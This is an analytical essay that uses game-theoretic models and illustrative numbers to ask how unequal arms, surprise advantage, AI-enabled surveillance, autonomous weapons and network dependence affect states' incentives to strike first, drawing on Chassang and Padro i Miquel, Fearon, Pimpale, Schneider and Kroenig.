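Chassang and Padro i Miquel derive payoffs from weapons by letting the sides fight over a prize. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms, and each suffers damage that grows with the enemy's arms. Surprise multiplies the attacker's arms by a number above 1 and the victim's by a number below 1.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any real rivalry. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and damage equals the enemy's effective arms. With a modest surprise advantage, an attacker's arms count 1.5 times and a victim's count half. If each side has 2 units, the first attacker fights with 3 effective units against 1. It has a three in four chance of winning the prize, worth 7.5, and suffers damage of 1, so F is 6.5. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5, and suffers damage of 2, so W is 3. The victim of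 a surprise attack has a one in four chance, worth 2.5, and suffers damage of 3, so S is −0.5.

With a large surprise advantage, the multipliers are 2 and 0.25. The last column gives each side's tolerance if peace is worth 12. In the unequal cases, the stronger side has 3 units and the weaker side has 1. Both sides have equally good weapons, so strength here means quantity.

| Surprise advantage | Arms | Side | F | W | S | W − S | Tolerance if V = 12 |
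|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2 and 2 | Each | 6.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 61% |
| Modest | 3 and 1 | Stronger | 8.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 54% |
| Modest | 3 and 1 | Weaker | 3.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3 | 74% |
| Large | 2 and 2 | Each | 8.39 | 3 | −2.89 | 5.89 | 38% |
| Large | 3 and 1 | Stronger | 9.35 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 5.77 | 31% |
| Large | 3 and 1 | Weaker | 6.52 | −0.5 | −5.6 | 5.1 | 52% |

These payoffs determine how much peace must be worth before it can last. A lower threshold makes peace easier to keep.

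| Surprise advantage | Arms | V needed with full information | V needed under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2 and 2 | 6.5 | 10.00 |
| Modest | 3 and 1 | 8.5 | 9.91 |
| Large | 2 and 2 | 8.39 | 14.28 |
| Large | 3 and 1 | 9.35 | 13.54 |

With full information, inequality makes peace harder to keep. With a modest advantage, the stronger side can expect 8.5 from a surprise attack, compared with 6.5 when arms are equal. Under strategic risk, inequality makes peace slightly easier, because both sides have less reason to hurry. The stronger side has less to fear from a small force, and a weaker side under attack would probably lose whether it attacked at the same moment or waited. But the improvement, from 10 to 9.91, is less than one percent, which is too small to base a policy on. Peace also depends more on the stronger side, whose tolerance falls from 61 to 54 percent while the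 weaker side's rises to 74 percent.

In this example, surprise matters far more than inequality in arms. A large advantage from surprise, rather than a modest one, raises the value peace must have to last by about 4 points whether or not arms are equal, while inequality lowers it by less than 1. If peace is worth 12, it can last with the modest advantage but not with the large one.

The benefit of inequality also depends on the weaker side keeping some weapons. If the stronger side has all 4 units, it can take the prize without suffering any damage, so attacking is worth 10 to it and peace must be worth at least that. It has no attack to fear, but the weaker side can no longer deter it. Peace is easiest to keep when the weaker side has roughly 0.6 of the 4 units, which lowers the value peace must have to about 9.88. Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove more generally that when one side becomes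 overwhelmingly strong and damage has a ceiling, peace requires the weaker side to be able to do enough harm to make a predatory attack unattractive. They call the favorable situation "restrained superiority" and suggest that outsiders who try to equalize the strength of two hostile groups may do harm. The abstract of the journal version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), makes the similar claim that asymmetry in military strength can help keep the peace.

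Adding weapons to both sides can have opposite effects on greed and fear. With the large surprise advantage and full information, doubling both arsenals from 2 units to 4 lowers how much peace must be worth to prevent war from 8.39 to 7.89, because war becomes more destructive. Under strategic risk, the same doubling raises the required value from 14.28 to 15.78, because the victim of a surprise attack suffers most of the extra damage. With the modest advantage, the two effects cancel out and the required value stays at 10 however many weapons the two sides add.

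If both sides face ruin whoever starts the war, neither has much reason to strike first. For this reason, Chassang and Padro i Miquel think nuclear weapons may have kept the Cold War peace while rifles fuel civil wars. The weapons that endanger peace are those that make being the victim of a surprise attack much worse than being the attacker. Whether intelligent weapons do this depends on how much of the victim's force survives the first day.

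### When only one side is better at surprise

A lead in technology differs from a lead in numbers. Chassang and Padro i Miquel give both sides the same surprise multipliers, but their formula also works if the multipliers differ. Suppose each side has 2 units of arms, but the leading state has the large surprise advantage and the weaker state, meaning the one with older technology, has the modest one.

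The leading state's F rises to 8.39 while its preemptive incentive stays at 3.5, and the weaker state's F stays at 6.5 while its preemptive incentive rises to 5.89. The technology therefore gives the leading state more to gain from attacking and the weaker state more to fear from waiting. If peace is worth 12, the leading state's tolerance is 51 percent and the weaker state's is 48 percent, down from 61 percent for each when both had the modest advantage. The two tolerances add up to slightly less than 100 percent, so peace just fails.

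If the leading state also has 3 units of arms to the weaker state's 1, its tolerance is 47 percent and the weaker state's is 63 percent. Peace can last again, but it now takes less to make the leading state attack, because the weaker state can expect only 3.5 even from a surprise attack. Which side is closer to striking therefore depends on whether the lead comes from better surprise or larger forces. Real leading states often have both advantages, in proportions that their rivals can only estimate.

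### Arms that the other side can change or hide

Chassang and Padro i Miquel hold arms fixed and say that explaining how states choose them is an obvious next step. The assumption matters most where inequality helps keep the peace, because the weaker side has a strong reason to catch up. With the large surprise advantage, peace needs to be worth 13.54 when arms are 3 and 1. If the weaker side builds 2 more units to reach 3 and 3, the figure rises to about 15. The weaker side may still gain from building because it would do much better in a war, and an arms race could follow.

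Each side in the model also knows what weapons the other has, but Baliga and Sjöström examine a case in which it doesn't. A major power is deciding whether to attack a smaller country that may have weapons of mass destruction. The smaller country doesn't know whether the major power is greedy or fearful. A greedy power would attack an unarmed country to seize its resources, and a fearful one would attack an armed country to remove the threat. Suppose a greedy power holds back if it sees at least a 30 percent chance that the country is armed, and a fearful power holds back if it sees less than a 50 percent chance. If the smaller country keeps that chance at 30 percent and reveals nothing, neither kind of power attacks.

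If new surveillance technology shows the major power whether the country is armed, a fearful power attacks an armed country and a greedy one attacks an unarmed country. Better intelligence then makes war more likely, although most people would expect inspections and transparency to calm both sides. The argument holds only if the fearful power's threshold is higher than the greedy power's. If the thresholds are reversed, ambiguity can't prevent every attack. In the late 1990s, Saddam Hussein left it unclear whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, although it no longer did, and the United States invaded in 2003 with the stated aim of disarming it.

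### What bargaining changes

For simplicity, Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model assumes that both sides benefit equally from peace. It leaves bargaining to other work, so neither side can pay the other to keep the peace. In the example with 3 units against 1 and the modest surprise advantage, the stronger side is much closer to attacking, so a transfer from the weaker side would help. If the weaker side gives up 2.5 points of its benefit from peace, the average benefit required for peace under strategic risk falls from 9.91 to 9, compared with 10 for equal sides. With the large surprise advantage, a suitable transfer lowers the requirement for unequal sides only from 13.54 to about 13.4. Bargaining therefore strengthens the case that inequality can be stabilizing, though it does little to offset a large surprise advantage.

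The transfer helps only if the weaker side can trust that it will satisfy the stronger side, and how the two sides negotiate also matters. In Baliga and Sjöström's survey, a leader who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer sometimes risks a low one, and rejection leads to war. If a mediator instead proposes an equal split that binds both sides once they sign, there is an equilibrium in which both sign, but no mediator can bind two states in a crisis this way.

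*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models bargaining between sides of unequal strength. Each side can challenge the status quo by claiming more of a disputed territory, for instance by moving troops into it. If only one side does so, the other can concede or fight. If both do, their commitments are incompatible and war follows. Suppose a stronger power holds most of the territory and its share matches its strength, so that neither side has more reason than the other to make a claim. As the weaker power gains strength, it becomes bolder and its rival more cautious. At first the weaker power's boldness has the larger effect, so war becomes more likely. Once the weaker power is strong enough, its rival usually concedes, and the risk of war falls.

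Baliga and Sjöström also find that making war more costly can make it more likely. Each state will concede more to avoid a costlier war, so challenging it becomes more profitable, and both may challenge at once. A further increase in cost makes both sides more careful only when war is already so costly that the other side would give up everything. In Fearon's model, a higher cost of war always widens the bargaining range. This is because Fearon's states weigh an attack against a division already in place, while Baliga and Sjöström's states can grab territory and dare the other to respond. The weaker state in the island crisis might well prefer landing a few soldiers on the island to firing its missiles.

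### Retaliation that survives

In the worked example, surprise weakens all of the victim's weapons alike, but a second-strike force can still retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose one state also has such a force, and it inflicts a further loss of 5 on the enemy however the war begins. The enemy's F, W and S all fall by 5. Its preemptive incentive stays the same, because it suffers the extra loss whether it moves first or second, but it has much less to gain from attacking.

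With the large surprise advantage and arms of 3 and 1, peace must be worth at least 13.54 if neither side has such a force. That figure falls to 12.1 if only the stronger side has one, 11.0 if only the weaker side does, and 8.5 if both do. The weaker side's force lowers it more because the stronger side is more tempted to attack. But if a disarming strike would destroy the force before its owner could use it, the attacker's F doesn't change and peace is no easier to keep. Losing a secure force would therefore reduce stability more in this example than any change in the ordinary arms.

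Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to have this effect. For leaders who judge by averages, a 10 percent chance of losing 50 counts as much as a sure loss of 5. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models a crisis in which neither state would deliberately start a nuclear war over the disputed asset, but conventional fighting still carries a nuclear risk. Conventional forces then change both the balance of power and the danger of nuclear war, so treating an arsenal as a single number is too simple.

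Defenses can undo the benefit of a secure force. If the stronger side could stop all the weaker side's retaliation, the value that peace needs would rise from 11.0 back to 13.54. But a state that feels safe behind its defenses has less reason to strike out of fear. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel 2008) weighs these effects for two otherwise equal countries, only one of which acquires missile defenses or bunkers. With full information, the defenses always make peace harder to keep because they protect an aggressor from retaliation. Under strategic risk, the result can go either way, but the defenses reduce fear only in the opening round of a war, while they weaken retaliation in every later round. If governments care enough about the future, the effect on retaliation is larger and the defenses are destabilizing, unless they are far more useful to the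 victim of a surprise attack than to anyone else.

An ally that promises to fight only if its partner suffers an unprovoked attack makes the partner less afraid to wait, without helping it if it starts a war itself. This works only if the ally can tell who attacked first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel warn that where it can't, the alliance has the same drawback as a shield.

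## Why a leading state may be tempted to strike first

A state that is better at surprise has more to gain from attacking, but a weaker state's ability to retaliate removes much of that gain. Intelligent weapons could make striking first more tempting in three ways. They could let the leading state destroy the forces that would retaliate. They could make fighting so little of a burden that the leading state attacks over disputes it used to ignore. They could also leave the leading state so dependent on data networks that it is afraid to let its enemy move first.

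### Finding and destroying every launcher

Much of the data needed for a disarming strike may already exist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, so engineers have pictures they can use to train software to recognize them. Such software could go through the backlog and shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb.

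After finding a launcher, the attacker has to tell it from a decoy, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it drives away. A truck-mounted launcher traveling at 40 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within about 7 kilometers of its last known position after 10 minutes. After 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometers. If one nuclear warhead wrecks any truck within 3 kilometers, the attacker needs about 5 warheads to cover the possible area after 10 minutes and about 45 after 30 minutes. Faster missiles and better tracking therefore partly substitute for each other.

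The attacker also has to succeed against nearly every target. Suppose the weaker state has 100 launchers, and the chance of destroying one doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers will almost always leave at least one to retaliate with, and even with a 99 percent chance, at least one will survive nearly two times in three. These percentages cover the whole sequence of finding, identifying, transmitting and hitting. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only about 96 percent of the time, which leaves 4 launchers on average and a 2 percent chance that none survive. To reach 99 percent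 overall, each step would have to work about 99.75 percent of the time.

Failures may also be connected. If recognition software has a 95 percent chance of working perfectly and a 5 percent chance of mistaking decoys for launchers everywhere, the average number of surviving launchers is still 5, but the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying everything and a 5 percent chance of facing all 100 launchers. Those odds look much more tempting. But the attacker would have to trust the 95 percent figure, which it could fully test only by attacking.

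Nuclear strategists disagree about how many surviving enemy weapons an attacker would accept, and the question is a political one. Winter-Levy said that most academics think retaliation by even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so devastating that destroying the rest would gain the attacker little. American policy has long favored *damage limitation*, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

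Disagreement about how much harm a few missiles would do matters most when the leading state thinks the enemy may fire anyway. Suppose the enemy would fire all 100 of its missiles if it attacked first, but only the 5 that survived if the leading state struck first. A government that counts only the missiles landing on its own territory should strike if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 5 percent. A government that thinks 5 missiles would do 80 percent as much harm as 100 should wait unless that chance is above 80 percent. Two governments with the same weapons and warnings could therefore make opposite choices.

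Some leading states are looking for targets other than nuclear launchers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the United States was then trying to find missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere, while China mainly wanted to track ships and aircraft, and Russia wanted to disrupt the movement of NATO forces into Eastern Europe. American launchers can be targets too. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats the survival of US Army and Marine Corps missile launchers against Chinese forces as an open question. In a conventional war, either side could have reason to hit the other's launchers early.

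### Why a perfect strike is hard

Submarines are harder to find than trucks, and missing one matters more, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels far but becomes distorted on the way, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Software might find faint patterns by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a submarine's wake. But Horowitz thinks that following even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that navies would first need better batteries and smaller electronics.

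Navies have tracked hidden submarines without modern AI. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a study of American intelligence, the United States followed enemy submarines and mobile missiles much more successfully than most analysts believed. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain gave a Soviet submarine's rough position, which American aircraft and submarines then narrowed down. When longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay closer to home, the US Navy towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale thinks the United States has probably since lost the ability to track Russian and Chinese submarines with high confidence.

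This history suggests that a state's hiding place for its weapons can fail for years before the state adapts. It is weaker evidence that a disarming strike would work. Winter-Levy said that the American advantage was never large enough for such a strike, and the United States did not attempt one.

The owners of launchers can also respond cheaply by stretching netting over roads, moving at night or under cloud, driving faster and building decoys. Suppose the weaker state mixes its 100 launchers with 400 decoys that the attacker can't tell apart from them, and the attacker has enough weapons for 200 vehicles. Even if every weapon hits, an average of 60 real launchers survive. Better recognition software could undo this if it found a difference between the decoys and the real launchers, but the weaker state could respond without equally good AI by changing the decoys or adding equipment to the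 real launchers so that they look like the decoys.

Fearon takes the objections further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), by asking what even an extremely capable AI could not do. It could not predict which way a general would send a convoy if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could hide small nuclear weapons inside the enemy's country or on the seabed. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy navy.

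Some of these responses would make the world more dangerous, even though they make a disarming strike harder. Weapons hidden abroad could go off by accident, and launchers that drive faster crash more often.

No government can rehearse a whole disarming strike, which Fearon considers one of the main weaknesses of such an attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work together on the first attempt. A national air traffic system is also complex, but its operators learn from running it every day. Simulations of a strike would depend on assumptions about enemy countermeasures that nobody could check beforehand. Winter-Levy sees the same difficulty with a cyberattack on nuclear command systems, because testing it on the real networks could look like the start of a war.

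Fearon therefore doubts that better odds would lead a government to plan a disarming strike when there is no crisis. He thinks the greater danger is mutual fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war, when the prospect of disarming the enemy gives each side another reason not to wait. Horowitz worries that, as long as militaries trust new AI systems too much, they may take more risks in a crisis because they overestimate what their surveillance can detect. A leading state could strike first because its software was wrong about the launchers, and learn of the error only when the enemy retaliated.

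### Could a large lead in AI change the odds?

These objections assume that the weaker state has time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could deny it that time. In Pimpale's view, a disarming strike is physically possible but has so far cost too much. The attacker would have to destroy the silos, launchers and submarines, prevent the enemy from launching on warning, shoot down whatever survived, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

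Pimpale's argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the cost of countering a weapon relative to the cost of the weapon itself. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defending state can't keep up. But if AI did most of the design and engineering work for one side only, that side's interceptors might cost $100,000 while enemy missiles still cost $1 million. The leading state could then afford swarms of radar satellites to detect submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce deaths from an attack on nuclear forces from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

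Pimpale thinks AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The estimate's assumption about software is easy to accept, because programmers already use AI widely and the length of the tasks it can complete has been growing exponentially.

The assumption about hardware is more doubtful. At two rocket companies Pimpale examined, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of the original total, a twofold or threefold saving. A tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent as well. Pimpale argues that many purchased parts are expensive because of engineering and testing. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its physical components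 cost perhaps a few thousand.

This argument is strongest for specialized parts made in small numbers. If a state built 100,000 interceptors, it would spread the design costs over so many units that factories, materials and launches would probably make up most of the total cost. A favorable cost-exchange ratio against missiles is also not enough, because the weaker state could respond with decoys instead.

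Missile defenses could stop some of the missiles that survive a first strike, but decoys would make this much harder. If a strike destroyed 95 of 100 single-warhead missiles, defenses that stopped four out of five survivors would let only one through on average, the same number as a 99 percent strike with no defenses. According to Pimpale, the existing American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Against 5 surviving missiles, the United States could fire eight or nine interceptors at each and, if their failures were unrelated, stop nearly all of them. But if each missile released 10 convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 55 objects, and on average more than half of the real warheads would get through.

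Pimpale's disarming strike would be easiest in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garages and only a few submarines are at sea, but a strike then would not be preemptive. In a crisis, the weaker state raises its alert and sends the launchers out, so it becomes harder to disarm just as the fear of attack rises. The leading state's temptation to strike might therefore peak early in a crisis, before the launchers leave their garages. An early sign that the weaker state was preparing to disperse them could push the leading state to attack.

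Pimpale admits that such a strike would need months of preparation across several branches of the military, and that a leak would probably lead the target to disperse its forces. Building the satellites and interceptors would also take an estimated two to five years and be visible, which would give the target time to expand or hide its forces. Winter-Levy points out that software is different, because rivals might not notice if a state learned to extract launcher positions from images it already had. Such a breakthrough could open a window of opportunity without warning, but it would not provide the interceptors needed to stop missiles from launchers that survived the strike.

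Not everyone who thinks a disarming strike might be possible thinks it would be worth trying. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, argues that a large technological lead could make such a strike succeed, but that the leading state couldn't be certain enough of success to justify the risk. Pimpale also suggests that the leading state could make its superiority public instead of attacking, and the weaker state might then give in without a fight. But this would show the weaker state what to defend against.

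### Cheaper force and cheaper threats

A state with intelligent weapons may also be able to win by threat if its opponent has none. In *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, Ciara Sterbenz and Robert Trager argue that the effect depends on how much harm the opponent can do in return. They call two states *symmetric* if a war would harm them about equally, and *asymmetric* if it would harm one of them far less. Autonomous weapons can keep a leading state's soldiers out of danger, but they can't protect its cities from an enemy that can bombard them.

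In the model, a state is willing to fight when its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its cost of war. In the illustrative numbers below, autonomous weapons save the leading state 30 units of cost in both cases, and an equal rival can do 200 units of damage to the leading state's cities.

| Opponent | Leading state's chance of winning | Cost of war before and after | Smallest prize worth fighting for, before and after |
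|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker state | 90% | 40, then 10 | 44, then 11 |
| Equal rival | 50% | 240, then 210 | 480, then 420 |

Many disputes with the much weaker state are now worth fighting over when they were not before, but the threshold for fighting an equal drops by only an eighth.

"Equal" here refers to the harm each side can do, so a poor state with nuclear weapons can count as an equal. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to that of the United States but whose nuclear forces he considers enough to make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win. A successful disarming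 strike would restore the stronger side's advantage, and cheap drones would then reduce that side's losses.

Cheaper force can make threats easier to believe, so it does not have to lead to more attacks. A state that is bluffing can make the same threat as one that means it, so governments have often shown that they are serious by doing something costly, such as mobilizing an army. Sterbenz and Trager argue that this signal only needs to be costly relative to the war. If the leading state could win at little cost, sending a few drones to the border may be enough to convince the weaker state to concede.

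The number of wars may rise or fall, depending on how many new disputes the leading state pursues. For example, it might once have threatened weaker states in 10 serious disputes a decade. In 4 of them, the weaker state doubted the threat and refused to comply, and the leading state attacked. With autonomous weapons, its threats are more believable, so weaker states refuse in only 1 dispute in 10. But if it also makes threats in 30 smaller disputes that it would once have ignored, it faces 4 refusals in all and fights as many wars as before. With 50 smaller disputes, it fights 6.

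Sterbenz and Trager give reasons to expect refusals to stay common. Quiet diplomacy can persuade an opponent when the state making a demand is visibly risking something, but a much stronger state risks little, so its private warnings reveal little about what it will do. It may rely instead on a reputation for carrying out threats. A reputation can prevent wars by making threats clearer, but concern for reputation can also lead the weaker state to refuse so that others won't think it is easy to push around, and the stronger state to attack so that others will believe its next threat. Sterbenz and Trager think this usually makes conflict more likely.

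Sterbenz and Trager offer some historical evidence that states enter new conflicts when they can use force with little loss. The United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, whereas in Vietnam it lost 10 percent of its aerial personnel. They suggest that the low cost of drones, as well as the war on terror, may explain American involvement in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen. This evidence is only suggestive, because the attacks of September 2001 gave the United States a strong reason to fight in the region even with heavy losses, and many of the drones' targets were armed groups, which a government might not trust to keep a bargain.

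The advantage may not last, either. Sterbenz and Trager mainly consider a state with autonomous weapons facing one without them. If the weaker state gets its own drones, it can inflict heavier losses on an attacker. Fearon guesses that once several states have advanced AI, it will favor defense in conventional war, because attacking forces are exposed when they cross open ground. In his examples, drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine stop Russian advances.

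The ability to use force cheaply does not by itself give a leading state a reason to hurry, though it does give it a reason to attack. If it would win no matter who moved first, it can make a demand and wait for the answer. Speed matters more against a powerful rival, where Sterbenz and Trager worry that autonomous weapons able to quickly disable an enemy's forces could make first strikes more attractive. They also note that an autonomous system would not panic as humans do, which might make war less likely, and they leave the question open.

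### Fear of losing the network

A military strength can become a reason to attack. Japan's navy ran on oil, and a US embargo in 1941 threatened to leave its ships without fuel, which weighed heavily in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider uses this example in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Center for a New American Security, 2016). She argues that digital networks now create a similar *capability-vulnerability paradox*. Networks make a military more effective, but a military that can't fight without them has more to lose if the enemy attacks its networks first.

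Schneider distinguishes three kinds of military. A *digitally independent* one hardly uses networks, so it fights less well but has little that hackers could disrupt. A *digitally enabled* one uses networks but can operate without them, for example by aiming a missile with the launcher's own radar when the link to other radars fails. A *digitally dependent* one can no longer operate without them. In 2016, Schneider thought that few if any militaries were fully dependent, but that the United States was moving in that direction.

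The paper gives examples of military systems that digital technology made more vulnerable. An upgrade to an old Soviet air-defense missile, the SA-3, raised its advertised chance of destroying a target from 50 percent to between 72 and 99 percent. But it also connected the missile to networks that an enemy could attack, and crews who relied on automated displays might no longer notice false information. The US Air Force sent data from many aircraft to 12 processing centers that handled about 20 terabytes a day, which made those centers valuable targets. A team of US Navy testers broke into the maintenance system of the F-35 fighter without being noticed. Schneider warned that an enemy who did the same could ground the planes if there was no manual backup.

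When the leading state depends on its network, the weaker state has a reason to attack the network first, since it expects to lose if the network keeps working. The leading state has a reason to destroy the weapons that threaten the network before the weaker state uses them. The table compares two militaries that the leading state could build, assuming that the weaker state has a military strength of 30 and that each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. The leading state keeps its network if it strikes first and loses it if the weaker state does.

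| Leading state's military | Strength with the network | Strength without it | Chance of winning if it strikes first | Chance of winning if the weaker state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally dependent | 120 | 30 | 80% | 50% |
| Digitally enabled | 90 | 70 | 75% | 70% |

In Fearon's terms, the first-strike advantage is 0.30 for the dependent military and 0.05 for the enabled one. If war would cost the two sides a total of 0.20, no peaceful division can last when the leading state's military is dependent, but one can when it has good backups. Backups reduce the weaker state's temptation just as much, since striking first raises its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent against the dependent military but only from 25 to 30 percent against the enabled one. Building backups lowers the leading state's own chance of winning by 5 percentage points if it strikes first and raises it by 20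 if it doesn't.

The example assumes that striking first saves the network, but it may not. The leading state can bomb jammers and antisatellite missiles if it can find them, but it can't easily bomb computer code, and hackers can work from almost anywhere. If a first strike saves the network only half the time, the leading state's average chance of winning falls to 65 percent. The first-strike advantage drops to 0.15, and a peaceful division is possible again. So the leading state has a reason to attack out of fear only if the attack would remove the threat.

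Schneider also assumed that attacking networks was easier than defending them, which was the common view at the time. She acknowledged that innovation might change this, and AI could help either side by finding flaws for attackers to exploit or defenders to repair. Fearon thinks uncertainty about cyberattacks could sometimes make war less likely. A commander who can't tell whether the enemy has secretly entered their own military's systems may hesitate to start a complicated operation. This restraint would disappear if one side could find all the intruders in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks.

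Sterbenz and Trager expect jamming to push states toward weapons that can keep fighting without a data link. This would reduce the fear of losing the network, but it would also leave commanders less able to call off an attack.

Schneider recommends keeping manual backups, training soldiers to work offline and planning campaigns that don't depend on any one network. These measures take time and money away from making the most of the technology. A government that cares mostly about how its forces perform when everything works will therefore underinvest in backups, even though they would reduce both sides' reasons to strike first.

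### Aims and the value of waiting

Each of these arguments starts with what weapons make possible. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, objects that states usually use new technology to pursue aims they already had. He divides the major powers into those that want to preserve the international order, such as the United States and its allies, and those that want to change it, such as Russia and China. In his view, a technological advantage could tempt Russia or China to seize territory from a neighbor, and nuclear war could follow if the United States tried to defend that neighbor. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using the same advantage to attack Russia or China.

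Kroenig supports this with the record of the United States after the Cold War, when it had a large military lead and did not attack its nuclear-armed rivals. He adds that the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. The American record is the more useful evidence because it shows a leading state choosing not to attack when it had the opportunity, but it is ambiguous, since Russian nuclear weapons would have deterred an attack whatever the United States wanted. The period when the United States alone had nuclear weapons is a better test. Winter-Levy said that the United States held back then partly because its leaders didn't want to start another war or be seen as aggressors, and doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack.

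Kroenig also questions whether equality makes peace safer. When two states are equally strong, each can believe that it would win, which makes it harder to agree on a settlement. If one is clearly stronger, both can predict the result and bargain accordingly. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model supports this argument only while the weaker side keeps enough weapons to deter an attack.

The main difficulty for Kroenig's argument is that governments can't observe each other's aims directly. A Chinese general who sees American satellites following Chinese launchers can't be sure that the United States only wants to preserve the present order. That order also includes arrangements China wants to change, such as Taiwan's status. Kroenig's division also explains less about weak states than about major powers. He expects the United States and its allies to use force against regional opponents such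 as Iran and North Korea if necessary. A state that is content with its position may still attack others to protect it, especially when the target can do little harm in return. A leading state's aims therefore help to explain which disputes it cares about, but whether it dares to attack also depends on the opponent's ability to retaliate.

Kroenig's criticism of use-it-or-lose-it pressure also applies to leading states. He calls the idea a false dilemma, because a state in a crisis has choices besides launching its weapons or waiting for an enemy to destroy them. A leading state can put its submarines to sea, disperse its aircraft, repair its networks or negotiate. It can safely choose these options if its own retaliatory forces would survive an attack. Horowitz similarly expects states that are confident in their second strike to take fewer risks with AI.

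The leading state may also gain by waiting. If its sensors are improving faster than the weaker state can hide its launchers, it will have a better chance of a successful strike next year than today. It can also use its growing lead to bargain, and may never need to attack. Waiting is harder to justify if the state expects to lose its advantage soon, because a rival is catching up or the targets are about to move. In the island crisis, the leading state faced this loss when the weaker state's launchers left their garages for the forest. A leading state that could retaliate even after a surprise attack could let them leave, since firing them would still be disastrous for the weaker state. But a leading state whose safety depended on destroying the launchers would have wanted to strike before they left.

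## Why a weaker state may be tempted to strike first

The weaker state in the island crisis also knows that its launchers are easiest to destroy in their garages. If the leading state is tempted to hit them there, the weaker state has a reason to fire them first. This is called use-it-or-lose-it pressure. As the models of unequal strength showed, a weaker state usually gains less from a surprise attack than a strong one does, so most of its temptation comes from fear of being struck first.

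### How the pressure builds

A weaker state may be tempted to strike first if its forces would not survive an attack. Suppose it keeps 20 launchers in four garages, and the leading state knows where they are. Crews need an hour to drive the launchers out, but enemy missiles could arrive within ten minutes. If the weaker state waits for clear proof of an attack, it will be too late to save the launchers and probably too late to fire them. Its government therefore has to decide whether to strike when an attack only seems likely, on evidence such as drones flying nearby.

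The leading state may be able to prevent retaliation without finding the launchers. If only one person can order a launch, an attacker can kill that person or cut the lines that carry the order. A government that fears this has to act even sooner, because its orders must reach the crews before the first missile lands.

The weaker state can then fire, disperse its forces or concede. Dispersal is often the best choice and is a large part of why Kroenig calls use-it-or-lose-it a false dilemma. But dispersal can alarm the enemy, and according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), nuclear forces that hide in remote areas may lose contact with their commanders and take no part in retaliation. Conceding ends the crisis if the leading state wants only the island. If the leading state wants to remove the government,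 or the government thinks so, the government has little it can concede.

Suppose the weaker government cares only about its own survival, which is certain if nobody attacks. If it fires first, it estimates a 30 percent chance of surviving, because damage to the leading state's airfields might persuade that state to settle. If it waits and loses its launchers in an attack, it estimates a 10 percent chance. It should then wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 78 percent. This threshold is its tolerance in Schelling's sense. If its launchers were well hidden, it might have a 25 percent chance of surviving an attack, and its tolerance would be 93 percent. If it could retaliate just as well after an attack as before one, it would have no reason to fire first, however likely an attack was.

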